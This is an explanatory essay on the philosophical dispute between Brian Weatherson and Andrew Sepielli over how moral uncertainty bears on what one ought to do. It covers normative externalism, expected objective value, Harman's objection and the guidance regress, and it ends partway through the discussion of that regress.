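# Brian Weatherson and Andrew Sepielli on what to do when you are unsure what is right

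## What do Weatherson and Sepielli disagree about?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral claims are true. It can remain even when a person knows all the relevant non-moral facts. For example, someone may know exactly how cattle live and die on farms and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat them. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what such a person ought to do, and whether she should give any weight to a moral view she thinks is probably false.

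Andrew Sepielli, a professor of philosophy at the University of Toronto, thinks she should. He holds that, in an important sense of "ought", what a person ought to do depends on how probable the competing moral views are. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, holds that the standards that matter most do not depend on what she believes, or has reason to believe, about morality. He thinks that if eating beef is in fact permissible, the mere chance that it is wrong gives her no reason to order something else.

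Centuries ago, Catholic theologians argued about when the chance that an act is sinful makes a person guilty for doing it, as Sepielli (2016) recounts in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*. "Rigorists" held that any chance was enough, "laxists" that any chance of the act's being innocent cleared the person, and others took positions in between. They all assumed that the chances mattered somehow, as did the philosophers who later revived the subject. Sepielli, who started from the same assumption, writes that he had found it obvious. He now calls it moral uncertaintism, a name that comes from one of its critics, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman.

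### Carla, Martha and Agnes

Weatherson is another of those critics, and his three main examples show the dispute most clearly. In the first, from *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014), Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is pretty sure contains sweetening syrup. Then she remembers that a similar bottle held arsenic a week ago. She thinks she threw that one out, but she isn't certain.

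Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She prefers steak, and after reading the relevant biology and philosophy she has concluded that eating it is not wrong, though she has some doubt, as with any philosophical conclusion. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. She has also done the reading, and is pretty sure, but not certain, that a foetus at this stage does not matter morally in a way that would make abortion wrong.

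Weatherson stipulates that all three women are right. The bottle holds sweetener, and in the example eating meat and having the abortion are both permissible. The women could therefore do wrong only by taking a risk. Each also has an alternative that she knows is morally safe (leave out the syrup, order the tofu, continue the pregnancy), and she would take it only to hedge against something she thinks unlikely. The assumption that the alternative is safe is least natural for Agnes. Sepielli points out that there are plausible arguments that carrying a pregnancy to term is the riskier choice, and Weatherson himself mentions that a person might have duties to herself that a needless sacrifice would breach.

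Carla's uncertainty is factual. She knows how much a human life matters but not what is in the bottle. Martha knows that a cow died for her steak, but she is unsure how much a cow's death matters. More chemistry would settle Carla's question, but more biology would not settle Martha's or Agnes's.

Both philosophers think that Carla does wrong if she pours in the syrup, even though nobody is harmed. They disagree about Martha and Agnes. Sepielli thinks the chance that eating meat is seriously wrong counts against eating the steak, much as the chance of arsenic counts against pouring the syrup. Weatherson thinks this chance affects neither what Martha should do nor how others should judge her. On his view, she may eat the steak because eating meat is permissible, and her confidence that it is makes no difference. If eating meat were wrong, she would do wrong by eating it, however confident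 she was and however carefully she had read.

Weatherson concedes that this view is not particularly intuitive. Carla and Martha both seem to raise the probability that something of moral importance dies, and one might think that is all recklessness is. Sepielli makes the same point in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose an asteroid has a 1-in-1000 chance of hitting the Earth in twenty years and wiping out humanity, and a million-dollar device, if built now, could deflect it. People should obviously build the device, although they will almost certainly have wasted the money. Sepielli asks why, if an improbable fact can determine a decision because the stakes are so high, an improbable moral claim cannot do the same.

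Turning this into a principle is the hard part. Weatherson sets out the reasoning he opposes as the "'Might' Argument": eating the steak might be wrong, eating vegetables is definitely permissible, so Martha should not eat the steak. The argument is missing a premise that links the chance that eating the steak is wrong to the conclusion that she should not eat it. The simplest candidate is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible.

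That candidate fails. Suppose Martha is sure of the principle, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and nearly sure that eating meat is, and she knows that she has these attitudes. She can deduce from the principle and her own small doubt that eating meat is wrong for her, so she cannot remain nearly sure that it is permissible. Anyone who accepted the principle and knew her own attitudes would have to be certain one way or the other about every question of this kind, which Weatherson reasonably calls absurd.

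The trouble comes from using "wrong" in the same sense for what Martha doubts and for the verdict on her. Defenders of moral caution usually separate the two. The philosopher Ted Lockhart, for instance, held something close to the view that it is *irrational* to choose what might be *wrong*. Because any such principle he refuted could be replaced by another, Weatherson instead attacks the likeness between Carla and Martha. He argues that a person who turned down the steak only to hedge would be acting from an unattractive motive. Sepielli also thinks that no premise will complete the "Might" Argument. Its premises sort acts only into wrong and permissible, and he thinks a verdict must consider how wrong the act would be and the reasons for it.

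### Two senses of "ought" and a formula

Sepielli separates the doubt from the verdict by distinguishing an objective from a subjective "ought". In *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (Sepielli, 2012), he gives the example of a pill that will kill James if he takes it, but which James reasonably believes will cure an illness. One observer, who knows what the pill will do, says that James ought not to take it. Another says that he ought to, given what he reasonably believes. Sepielli assumes that both may be right, because they are using "ought" in different senses. The objective "ought" depends on how things are, while the subjective "ought" is relative to beliefs, evidence or probabilities, and comes in several varieties depending on which of these is meant.

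James's mistake is about a pill, but Sepielli extends the subjective "ought" to doubts about morality as well. On his view, Martha can coherently think that eating steak is probably objectively permissible and still conclude that she subjectively ought to order the tofu, because eating steak might be objectively wrong.

To say how the chances bear on the verdict, Sepielli (2009), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do*, proposed that a person should choose the act with the highest expected objective value. One takes each moral claim about how the available acts compare, multiplies its probability by the value that the act would have if the claim were true, and adds up the results. With *p*(Tᵢ) for the probability of the moral view Tᵢ, and Vᵢ(A) for the value of act A if that view is true:

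EOV(A) = *p*(T₁) × V₁(A) + *p*(T₂) × V₂(A) + … + *p*(Tₙ) × Vₙ(A)

"Value" here means the strength of the reasons for an act, wherever they come from. Breaking a promise can have low value even if its consequences are good, so the formula does not assume that only consequences matter. The probabilities in the 2009 version are the person's own degrees of belief. Sepielli later replaced these with a less personal kind of probability.

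An example from Sepielli's 2012 paper shows why he does not tell people to do whatever is most likely to be best. Act A has a .51 chance of a value of 100 and a .49 chance of a value of −1,000,000. Act B is certain to have a value of 99. Act A will probably turn out better than B, but only by one point. Its expected value is (.51 × 100) + (.49 × −1,000,000) = 51 − 490,000 = −489,949, against 99 for B. Sepielli writes that "surely" B is what one subjectively ought to do. Someone who rejected his formula for a more cautious rule would agree, and he uses the example only to argue against always choosing the act most likely to be best. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* gives a similar moral example, in which a person is 51 per cent confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49 per cent confident that it would be monstrous.

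The formula does not always favour the safe option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Martha is 95 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible, and that tofu has a value of 0 and steak a value of 1 if she is right. Suppose also that eating the steak has a value of −1,000 if she is mistaken. The steak's expected value is then .95 − 50, or about −49, so she should order the tofu. If the wrong would be only −10, the steak's expected value is .95 − .5 = .45, so she should order the steak. Sepielli can therefore reject the "Might" Argument and still hold that moral risk matters.

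Hedden, who thinks the whole approach fails, writes out a fuller version in which factual doubt has a place of its own:

Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) Vᵢ(Oⱼ)

The inner sum weighs the possible outcomes Oⱼ of doing A, as valued by a single moral view, and includes Carla's doubt about the bottle. The outer sum weighs the moral views against one another and includes Martha's doubt. Weatherson objects to the outer sum, but he does not object to giving factual risk its weight, whether or not one uses this arithmetic. The outer sum also has a problem that troubles Sepielli's allies as much as his critics. Moral theories provide no common scale for comparing the size of a wrong according to one theory with the size of a wrong according to another, and Sepielli now accepts that his 2009 method for finding such a scale does not work.

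### Normative externalism

Weatherson's refusal to count Martha's doubt follows from a more general position, normative externalism. He defined it in 2014 as the view that the "most important norms" for guiding and judging what a person does and believes are external to that person. These norms apply to her even if she doesn't know what they are, has seriously false beliefs about them, lacks evidence that would make true beliefs reasonable, or has evidence that points the wrong way. In the book *Normative Externalism* (Weatherson, 2019), he again defends living up to the correct principles over living up to one's own. He writes that one should follow one's principles if they are good, but "because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field's 2020 review, *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*). The opposing family of views, normative internalism, holds that the most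 important standards depend on the person's own beliefs or evidence about what is right.

The definition covers belief as well as action. Russell (2020), reviewing *Normative Externalism*, describes Weatherson's example of Aki, who holds the mistaken theory that nobody should believe anything on the basis of testimony. A friend tells her that the Detroit Tigers won last night, and she believes it. Her theory implies that she is being irrational, but Weatherson calls her a paragon of rationality because her friend's word is good evidence.

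Weatherson's moral standards are "external" in the sense that they do not depend on the agent's view of them. The standard that applies to Carla can forbid endangering others, and it would do so even if she had convinced herself that poisoning guests is acceptable. Whether she breaks it can still depend on what she knows about the bottle. If the standards ignored everything in the agent's head, Carla would have done nothing wrong, since her bottle does hold sweetener.

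The words "most important" also leave room for lesser criticisms that do depend on what a person believes. In 2014 Weatherson considered someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it for a tastier lunch, when eating meat happens to be permissible. He was willing to call this person a hypocrite, but by 2019 he denied that hypocrisy is a vice.

As stated, the two positions do not quite contradict each other. One could hold that the most important standards do not depend on a person's moral doubts, and also that there is a further "ought", less important but still worth having, that does. The conflict comes from what each philosopher adds. Weatherson adopts what D. Moller, another writer on moral risk, had called the "extreme view", that people never need to take moral risk into account. Sepielli grants that what one objectively ought to do depends on which moral view is true,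 but he thinks this doesn't help someone who cannot tell which view that is, and that she needs an "ought" she can use.

The exchange ran for about ten years. Sepielli published the expected-value proposal in 2009, defended it at length in his 2010 dissertation, and turned to the nature of the subjective "ought" in his 2012 paper. Weatherson published *Running Risks Morally* in 2014, and its opening note thanks Sepielli, among others, for suggestions that improved it. Sepielli published two papers that same year, a short piece in *The Philosophers' Magazine* and *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…* (Sepielli, 2014), whose title refers to the regress that by then worried both men. He replied directly to Weatherson in 2016 and to Harman in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (Sepielli, 2017). Weatherson's book followed in 2019.

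## Which "ought" matters to someone unsure about morality?

In his 2012 paper, Sepielli defines the subjective "ought" in terms of the objective one. On his first definition, what people subjectively ought to do depends on what is believed or probable about whatever determines what they objectively ought to do. If utilitarianism is true, for example, people objectively ought to produce as much well-being as they can, and what they subjectively ought to do depends on how much well-being each act would probably produce. Sepielli finds this definition correct but too vague, because it doesn't distinguish "ought" from notions like "forbidden", whose subjective versions depend on the same probabilities.

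Sepielli defines what I subjectively ought to do as "the best try for me at doing what's objectively valuable". Defining it as the act with the highest expected objective value would be too narrow, because someone who prefers a more cautious rule would then be wrong by definition, even though her disagreement with Sepielli is about what to do, not about what a word means.

He writes "valuable" and not "best" because an act either is the best one available or isn't, so the best try at doing the best act is the act most likely to be best. In his example of acts A and B, choosing that way would mean risking disaster for one extra point. Value comes in degrees, and a good try at something that comes in degrees may give up some chance of the top result. For instance, the best way to try to make money on the stock market is not to put everything into high-risk penny stocks. The definition leaves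 open how to combine the degrees of value with their probabilities, and expected value is one answer.

Whether a try is good also depends on the information used to judge it. Sepielli imagines a man at a carnival game. The public evidence suggests that the surest way to win is to bounce the ball off the side wall, but the man thinks the ball won't bounce and that he should throw it straight at the hole. Bouncing the ball is the good try relative to the evidence, while throwing it straight is the good try relative to his beliefs. Sepielli accepts a subjective "ought" for each. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he also lists "oughts" relative to reasonable beliefs, degrees of belief and objective probabilities.

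The "ought" Sepielli cares about most is relative to what he now calls epistemic probability. A person who says "I'm 70 per cent confident that Frank is at the party" reports her state of mind. If she says "Frank's probably at the party", she expresses the same confidence, but she is talking about Frank. Sepielli thinks people deliberate in the second way. A doctor who is certain that a pill will cure her patient thinks about the patient, and she still does if she becomes unsure ("it will probably cure him, but it might kill him"). It would be strange if doubt made her think about her own psychology instead. Sepielli explains the word "probably" by the degree of belief it expresses, and does not regard epistemic probabilities as extra features of the world. But a person's confidence doesn't make her statement of probability true, just as believing that it is raining doesn't make it rain.

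Finally, subjective "oughts" come in orders, according to the level of doubt they take into account. Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, starts with doubt about what one objectively ought to do. A first-order example is that Martha ought to order the tofu, given the chance that eating meat is wrong. A second-order example is that she ought to order the tofu, given the chance that she should maximise expected value and the chance that she should just follow the most probable moral view. (In his 2017 paper he starts counting one step lower, with factual doubt like Carla's, so Martha's doubt about meat is second-order there.)

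Sepielli's theory would contradict itself if it didn't distinguish orders of subjective "ought". The correct rule for handling moral doubt might favour one act, while a sensible response to doubt about that rule favoured another, and each would be what Martha subjectively ought to do. Sepielli says these are two different "oughts", which can conflict without contradiction, just as an objective and a subjective "ought" can.

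### Hannah and Hannibal

These distinctions suggest a quick objection to Weatherson. Carla does nothing objectively wrong when she pours in the syrup, because the bottle holds sweetener. If she does wrong, it must be in a subjective sense, and perhaps Martha does wrong in that sense too. Weatherson replies with examples of two people who are badly mistaken rather than slightly unsure.

Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant for their anniversary. She has no reason to expect trouble, but the restaurant got bad supplies that day and her spouse becomes very ill. Hannibal, whom Weatherson borrows from Harman, is a father in the 1950s with the sexist attitudes typical of the time. He builds up a good college fund for his son but nothing similar for his daughter, who then can't afford to go. Both Hannah and Hannibal acted well according to their own beliefs, but both made things worse. Weatherson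 thinks that if they later see their mistakes, Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but need not reproach herself. He thinks Hannibal should feel ashamed and guilty, even though he was sincere and many people shared his views.

Weatherson infers that Hannibal did wrong in a sense in which Hannah did not. A wholly objective standard doesn't separate them, and neither does one that depends entirely on their own beliefs. What does separate them is a standard that combines a person's factual beliefs with the true morality:

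| | Given all the facts | Given the person's factual beliefs and the true morality | Given the person's factual and moral beliefs, including doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla pours in the syrup | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Martha eats the steak | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong, if the possible wrong is grave enough |
| Hannah chooses the restaurant | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Hannibal saves only for his son | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |

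This doesn't refute Sepielli, because his view already allows for Weatherson's standard. His 2012 paper distinguishes "oughts" that are relative to only a person's non-moral beliefs, only her moral beliefs, or all her beliefs. Subjective utilitarianism is of the first kind, since it makes what people ought to do depend on their beliefs about the effects of their acts, but not on whether they believe in utilitarianism. In 2017 Sepielli explicitly accepts a kind of subjective rightness that depends on factual probabilities and whichever moral theory is true. By that standard, Hannibal did wrong and Hannah did not. Hannibal is also a poor test of a theory about moral doubt, since he was sure of his views.

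The two cases are stronger evidence against the idea that Martha is to blame in the way Carla is. If guilt depends on Weatherson's standard, Carla has reason to feel guilty but Martha does not. Anyone who calls Martha reckless must either drop the suggestion that she should feel guilty or explain why her moral beliefs count against her when Hannibal's don't count in his favour.

### Hypocrites and fanatics

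Weatherson's standard also gives no grounds for criticizing the meat-eater he called a hypocrite in 2014, who mistakenly believes he is doing wrong. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, also acts against his moral beliefs when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but Weatherson thinks Huck is beyond reproach. His explanation is that Huck preserves a great good, Jim's freedom, while the meat-eater gets a small benefit for himself, and being willing to do what one believes is wrong for so little shows a bad character. On this account, acting against one's moral beliefs is at most a symptom of that bad character.

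Weatherson denies that Martha is also a hypocrite for eating the steak despite her doubt. He thinks it is clearly hypocritical to do what one disvalues, and much the same to do what one believes is less valuable, but not to do what one thinks *might* be less valuable. He adapts an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Annie values her close relationship with her brother Jack, but would not value it if he had done a certain horrible thing. Some evidence then makes her slightly less sure of his innocence. She values the relationship as much as before, and Weatherson sees nothing wrong with that. A small change in one's confidence that something has value need not change how much one values it.

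The example shows that Martha isn't a hypocrite, but Sepielli's argument doesn't depend on her being one. He can agree that her values should stay as they are and still ask what her best try would be, given that she might be wrong about the value of a cow's life.

Weatherson even accepts that there might be different orders of hypocrisy. Suppose someone's beliefs and values support one act, but she thinks they support another. If she does the act she thinks they support, she is a hypocrite without knowing it. If she does the act they really support, she is not an ordinary hypocrite, but she may be a second-order one. Weatherson says these aren't the worst offences, but that recognising them all is coherent. This is close to Sepielli's scheme. So in 2014 Weatherson could accept that standards relative to a person's beliefs exist, as long as nobody treated them as the most important ones.

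Weatherson was less accommodating by 2019. According to Russell, he argues in his book that people wish Robespierre, the architect of the French Revolution's Reign of Terror, had been *more* of a hypocrite and failed to live up to his principles. Russell answers that hypocrisy may be a vice only when the principles are good, just as promises create duties unless they are promises to do something horrendous.

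Robespierre is also the book's main example against the view that people should above all follow their own principles. An internalist can retreat to the more moderate view that people should follow the principles they have good reason to accept. Weatherson replies with a dilemma about what makes a reason good. Suppose first that good reasons depend on what the person thinks the evidence supports. Antoine, one of Weatherson's invented characters, concludes that pranksters who threaten about a hundred people with a prank should be killed, and he believes his evidence supports this. If his other beliefs and intuitions fit with this conclusion, the internalist has to approve of the killing. Suppose instead that good reasons depend on what the evidence really supports. Antoine then lacks good reason for his conclusion, but this standard no longer depends on what he thinks, so Weatherson can accept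 it too.

Russell thinks Weatherson has overlooked a third possibility, that people should do the best they can. Before deciding what is right, they should consider in good faith the evidence they have and the evidence they ought to have. This requires more than believing that the evidence supports them, but they don't have to be right about it. Russell suggests that Antoine didn't give the question enough thought and that Robespierre ignored what was obvious, so neither was doing his best.

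Russell's proposal deals with careless fanatics better than with careful ones. A fanatic might investigate thoroughly and still decide that the executions should go on, and Weatherson could then ask whether the fanatic's own view settles what counts as his best. Russell uses the idea mainly to decide who is to blame. If Huck weighed what his elders had taught him against what he had learned from knowing Jim, and turned Jim in, Russell would call him blameless but say he acted wrongly. That verdict is compatible with Weatherson's account of which acts are wrong. Russell's idea also differs from Sepielli's best try, which is a choice among acts given the probabilities and doesn't depend on how hard the person has worked to find the truth.

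In *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, Sepielli considers Cain, a fanatic who divides all his confidence among evil moral theories. An "ought" relative to Cain's degrees of belief would almost certainly require something evil. But Sepielli's "ought" is relative to epistemic probabilities, and he says the probability of Cain's theories is almost nil. When he says this, he is expressing his own confidence. Cain would put the probability high, and Sepielli thinks Cain is "just wrong". Sepielli therefore avoids approving of fanatics without appealing to what Cain's evidence supports. But Weatherson could reply that a standard which condemns Cain whatever he believes is already external to him.

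### Harman's objection

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) attacks uncertaintism through its connection with blame. She starts from the claim that people are to blame only for doing what they subjectively should not have done. For example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is the cure for his illness, but it turns out to be poison. She isn't to blame, because subjectively she did what she should. Harman argues that, according to uncertaintism, someone who is sure of a false moral view subjectively ought to act on it, and so would be blameless however terrible the act. She rejects uncertaintism because she thinks false moral views do not excuse people in this way. She admits that this premise is controversial and defends it only briefly in the paper. Weatherson also denies that moral ignorance excuses. He adds that even the philosophers who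 think it does treat it as an excuse for a wrong act, which implies that the act was wrong.

Harman gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to a conservative speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. He is 90 per cent sure that the speaker is mistaken and that he should keep his promise. But if the supposed wrong is grave enough, the remaining 10 per cent would make it more cautious to refuse, and uncertaintism would imply that he should. Harman finds this plainly false. Sue could reasonably resent her father, even if she knew that he was only avoiding a moral risk.

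Harman instead proposes "actualism", the view that what a person subjectively ought to do usually depends on her non-moral beliefs and on which moral theory is actually true. The same standard condemns Hannibal and can explain ordinary caution. Harman describes Barbara, a police officer who has promised to practise at a shooting range but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone. Harman thinks it adds nothing to say that she might also be doing something *wrong*.

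Uncertaintists may reply that they are talking about a different "ought", which depends on moral probabilities by definition. Harman answers with two examples about belief, both of which Sepielli quotes. In the first, Mary thinks that a bad way of reasoning is a good one. Harman says that even given everything Mary believes, she should not believe what this reasoning leads her to, because thinking that it is good doesn't make it good. Similarly, a person's moral beliefs may make no difference to what she ought to do given everything she believes. The uncertaintist could instead use an "ought" that is relative to moral beliefs alone. Harman compares this to asking what Nora should believe about the age of the Earth if she relies only on Tom, who says it is 6,000 years old. That question has an answer, but nobody needs to know it. On Harman's argument, then, uncertaintism is either false or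 uninteresting.

Sepielli's 2017 reply begins with epistemic probability. He is willing to grant that no interesting kind of rightness depends on a person's own moral degrees of belief. Bob may take the speaker's claim seriously, but Sepielli thinks the probability that women have such a "proper role" is about zero, so he need not say that Bob should refuse. He also suggests, without a worked-out theory, that a moral belief may excuse a person to the extent that it fits the epistemic probabilities. This suggestion needs some refinement, because someone might accept a humane but complicated theory with a hidden inconsistency. The probability of that theory is zero, yet believing it may still excuse her. Sepielli describes her failure as a lack of cleverness, whereas he sees Bob's as a failure of character.

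This works well for Bob because Sepielli and most of his readers are confident that the speaker is wrong. In Martha's case, however, Weatherson stipulated that eating meat is permissible, so a reader who accepts this should give zero probability to the claim that eating her steak is wrong. Epistemic probabilities then give the reader no grounds for criticising her. A reader also knows that Carla's bottle holds sweetener but still criticises Carla, and can do so only by going by Carla's own doubts or evidence. Sepielli can allow similar criticism of Martha relative to her moral evidence, but he has offered to give up criticism that depends on her moral degrees of belief. His "ought" is therefore more useful to Martha while she is deciding than to other people judging her.

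Sepielli replies to the charge that this "ought" is uninteresting by saying that Harman has picked a bad comparison. He agrees that some partial "oughts" are useless and gives two examples. If Nora's friend dares her to get a tattoo of the monster Cthulhu, she ought to get it if we count only the reasons in favour. If a button might kill someone and might save someone, she ought to press it if we count only the chance of saving a life. Both leave out something that matters to the choice. Sepielli says an "ought" based on moral probabilities matters because it identifies the best try for someone who doesn't know which moral view is true. He also suspects that his critics use it. If they faced a serious moral question they couldn't settle, they would try to consider the chances of different answers sensibly.

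Sepielli answers the charge of falsehood by distinguishing orders of rationality. He says Mary's conclusion is irrational relative to the beliefs she starts from but rational relative to her belief about what they support. Nothing is *overall* most rational for her to believe, in his view, because the two verdicts have no common measure. He treats action the same way, with Harman's actualism correctly describing one order of subjective rightness and moral probabilities determining the next. He thinks this explains why a person who settles on an act as right and then fails to do it is not functioning well as an agent, which actualism misses.

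By the end of this reply, Harman and Sepielli nearly agree about which "oughts" exist. Harman concedes that there is an "ought" relative to moral beliefs alone, and Sepielli concedes that the one relative to *all* the probabilities is "not that interesting". They disagree about whether the "ought" relative to moral beliefs alone deserves any attention.

### What makes an "ought" important?

Sepielli illustrates this kind of disagreement with an example from American football. In the 2000 draft, teams chose 198 players before Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks. The San Francisco 49ers had taken Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game for them. Some philosophers, whom Sepielli calls "Debaters", think there is a single correct answer to whether the 49ers should have chosen Brady. "Dividers" think they should have in one sense and should not have in another.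 Because Sepielli is a Divider, he cannot say that his "ought" gives the one true answer about Martha, so he has to explain what it is useful for.

One "ought" might count as more important than another if it wins when the two conflict. Sepielli doubts that a person who is deciding ever faces such a conflict. If she is sure what she objectively ought to do, she can do it, and if she isn't, she can't use the objective "ought" to choose an act. A well-known case from the philosopher Frank Jackson seems to be a counterexample. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient for a skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill knows that A is not what she objectively ought to prescribe, but that she subjectively ought to prescribe it. Sepielli thinks she has nothing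 left to decide, because when she judged that A was the best try, she had already taken into account that it was certain not to be the best drug. He compares her situation to a fair division of goods that is nobody's first choice. Once people have judged the division fair, they don't need to ask whether each person's first choice should override it.

An "ought" might also matter because of what it implies for later actions or for other people. Someone who thinks she acted wrongly may apologise or offer compensation, and if she thinks another person is acting wrongly, she may step in. Debaters can say that all this depends on what is right in a single, unqualified sense. A Divider can answer that one might as well ask directly who should apologise and whom to stop, questions Sepielli leaves to the rest of ethics. Weatherson's examples are most persuasive here because they depend on who ought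 to feel guilty, which Sepielli's "ought" was not designed to settle.

Weatherson and Sepielli could both be right if the "ought" that matters depends on what it is used for. Weatherson's would be the standard for judging people, and Sepielli's the standard for making decisions. But Weatherson would not accept that division. His normative externalism covers guidance as well as judgement, so he also has to show that Sepielli's "ought" would guide Martha no better than the moral truth would.

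## Can a rule for moral uncertainty guide action without a regress?

Sepielli's main argument for his "ought" is that people who feel torn between moral views can't act on any of them. In his 2012 paper, he imagines a millionaire offering to give $1,000 to whichever cause Sepielli chooses. If Sepielli is certain that he has most reason to choose Oxfam, he can choose it, and it would be odd to then ask what he subjectively ought to do. But suppose he thinks that the reasons for Oxfam may be much stronger or much weaker than those for PlanUSA, with Greenpeace in between either way. He can't choose among the three from these thoughts alone. He first needs a view about what to do given both possibilities, which is a view about what he subjectively ought to do.

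Sepielli limits the argument to conscious uncertainty, the doubt a person feels while deciding. If it applied to all doubt, people would need such a view before doing almost anything, since they would bet their lives on hardly any claim. Sepielli would not bet his life that a doorknob will stay on when he turns it, but he takes for granted that it will. Similarly, he can say his mother's name without thinking that he is saying whichever name is most likely to be hers.

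### A divided mind

A common explanation for why felt doubt would prevent a person from acting on a moral view is that people can only guide themselves by something in their own minds. Frank Jackson wrote that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind", and which act will have the best results is a fact about the outside world. Sepielli replies that someone who is certain which act will have the best results can guide herself by that thought, even if she is wrong, although the results are no more present to her mind than to a doubter's. "A divided mind" stops the doubter, rather than ignorance.

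This reply narrows Sepielli's disagreement with Weatherson. His objection to the moral truth as a guide isn't that it is external to Martha. If she felt sure that eating meat was permissible, she could act on that thought directly. He thinks she needs something else only when she feels torn.

He also considers the idea that felt doubt is a warning that one is about to act irrationally. But people can ignore warnings. Suppose someone answers an exam question, feels that she has misremembered, and then learns that a drug caused the feeling. She can safely keep her answer. If she had no idea of the answer to begin with, however, learning about the drug would not bring her any closer to one. Doubt of this kind makes her hesitate and also leaves her with no basis for choosing an answer.

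On Sepielli's account, an action is guided only if it makes sense to the person from the inside, and while she is torn, no option makes more sense to her than the others. He treats whether the action is rational as a separate question. Given her probabilities, one act might be rational because it has the highest expected objective value, yet still not make sense to her. Even if she works out which act that is, she can still wonder whether to maximise expected value or be more cautious. So she can also feel torn about the rule meant to help her, and Sepielli acknowledges that this threatens his view with a regress.

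### Weatherson's example

Weatherson uses this threat to answer an imagined critic who says that people need a standard they can live by, and that "do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be" isn't one. He replies that internalists disagree about which standard people should live by, and that internalism provides no way to settle their disagreement.

In his example, a woman must choose between four options. Option A is the right one, but she thinks it is horrible and won't consider it. She divides her confidence among three moral theories, X, Y and Z, which give the other options the values below. An option is permissible according to a theory if its value is zero or more.

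| Option | X (probability .5) | Y (probability .1) | Z (probability .4) | Probability that it is permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | .6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | .5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | .4 | −1 |

The expected value of D is (.5 × −1) + (.1 × −5) + (.4 × 0) = −1. Weatherson's paper gives −2, but the ranking doesn't change.

The woman turns to the philosophical literature and reads Ted Lockhart, who, on Weatherson's reading, recommends the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Then she reads Sepielli's 2009 paper, which recommends the option with the highest expected value, D. Each rule ranks the other's choice last. She could look for a theory of how to resolve the conflict, but finding one would be as hard as deciding which rule is right. So she adopts her own rule, which is never to choose an option that any plausible rule of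 this kind ranks last, and chooses C.

Weatherson asks what Lockhart and Sepielli can say about the woman who chooses C, though he doesn't argue that her choice is correct. If either says she should have followed his rule, he is judging her by a standard that she considered and sincerely declined to adopt. Weatherson thinks anyone with a theory of what people should do has to judge some people this way, because some will doubt the theory. "Every theorist has to be a little bit externalist," he writes, and he would rather the external standard concerned what is really valuable than a technical question about how to handle doubt.

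Sepielli's own account of trying makes the problem worse for him. Replying to Harman in 2017, Sepielli argued that an act can't be a person's best try unless she is sure that it is. He used this against Harman's actualism, which leaves a morally uncertain person uncertain what to do. But the woman in Weatherson's example is equally unsure about maximising expected value, so by the same argument Sepielli's rule doesn't identify her best try either.

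Sepielli gives separate answers to two questions. The first is what the woman ought to do if the rules for handling her doubts conflict. The second is how any rule can guide her if she can always doubt the next one.

### Solomon and Norman

Sepielli takes up the first question in a 2014 paper in *Noûs*. He imagines Solomon, who must decide the fate of a murderer named Norman. Solomon knows that punishing Norman would bring none of the future benefits usually hoped for from punishment. He thinks that retribution is probably a sufficient reason to jail Norman, though a weak one. But it might be no reason at all, in which case he would be locking a man up for nothing. He reads in a book on moral uncertainty that he should hedge against the graver wrong, which implies freeing Norman. Solomon thinks this advice is crazy. He decides that it is rational to do whatever is most probably right, and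 he jails Norman.

The book's author could insist that Solomon should have freed Norman, since a theory can be true even if he rejects it. But rationality is supposed to be sensitive to a person's perspective, and the author would be ignoring Solomon's. Sepielli gives a blunter version of the problem in The Philosophers' Magazine. Suppose a philosopher called Tim recommends a rule for moral uncertainty to someone who is then unsure whether the rule is right. If Tim replies that he has already answered and won't say more, he might as well have said at the start that morality settles what to do. If he offers a second rule for people who doubt the first, the two may conflict, and he has to say which one to follow. The first half of this dilemma is very close to Weatherson's objection.

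Sepielli responds by distinguishing two conceptions of rationality, perspectival and systemic. Systemic rationality comes in orders, as Sepielli's subjective "ought" does, so there may be no single thing that it is systemically rational for Solomon to do. One act may be rational given his doubt about retribution, and another given his doubt about hedging.

In a later survey, *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli adds that someone in Solomon's position would never experience this as a conflict, just as nobody making a decision faces a conflict between the objective and the subjective "ought". Such a person looks to a higher-order rule only when unsure of the rules below it.

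Separating the orders keeps Sepielli's theory consistent, but it also grants much of what Weatherson claimed. If the correct rule at each order applies to Solomon even though he rejects it, then each order has a standard external to him. Sepielli just thinks there are many such standards, while Weatherson thinks one matters most. Sepielli still has to explain why Solomon should care about a rule he rejects any more than about a moral truth he can't identify. His theory depends heavily on that explanation, because he wants these rules to guide people.

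### The guitar and the banjo

In his magazine article, Sepielli describes what he calls the guidance regress. He could deal with his doubts about consequences by maximising expected utility, but he is also unsure whether utilitarianism is true. A rule for moral uncertainty might help, but he can doubt that rule too, and any rule for handling that doubt, and so on without limit. It seems to follow that everything he does is a leap of faith, an act that no norm fully guides. Yet he makes his living "wallowing in uncertainty" and can't remember ever feeling that the regress had forced him to make such a leap.

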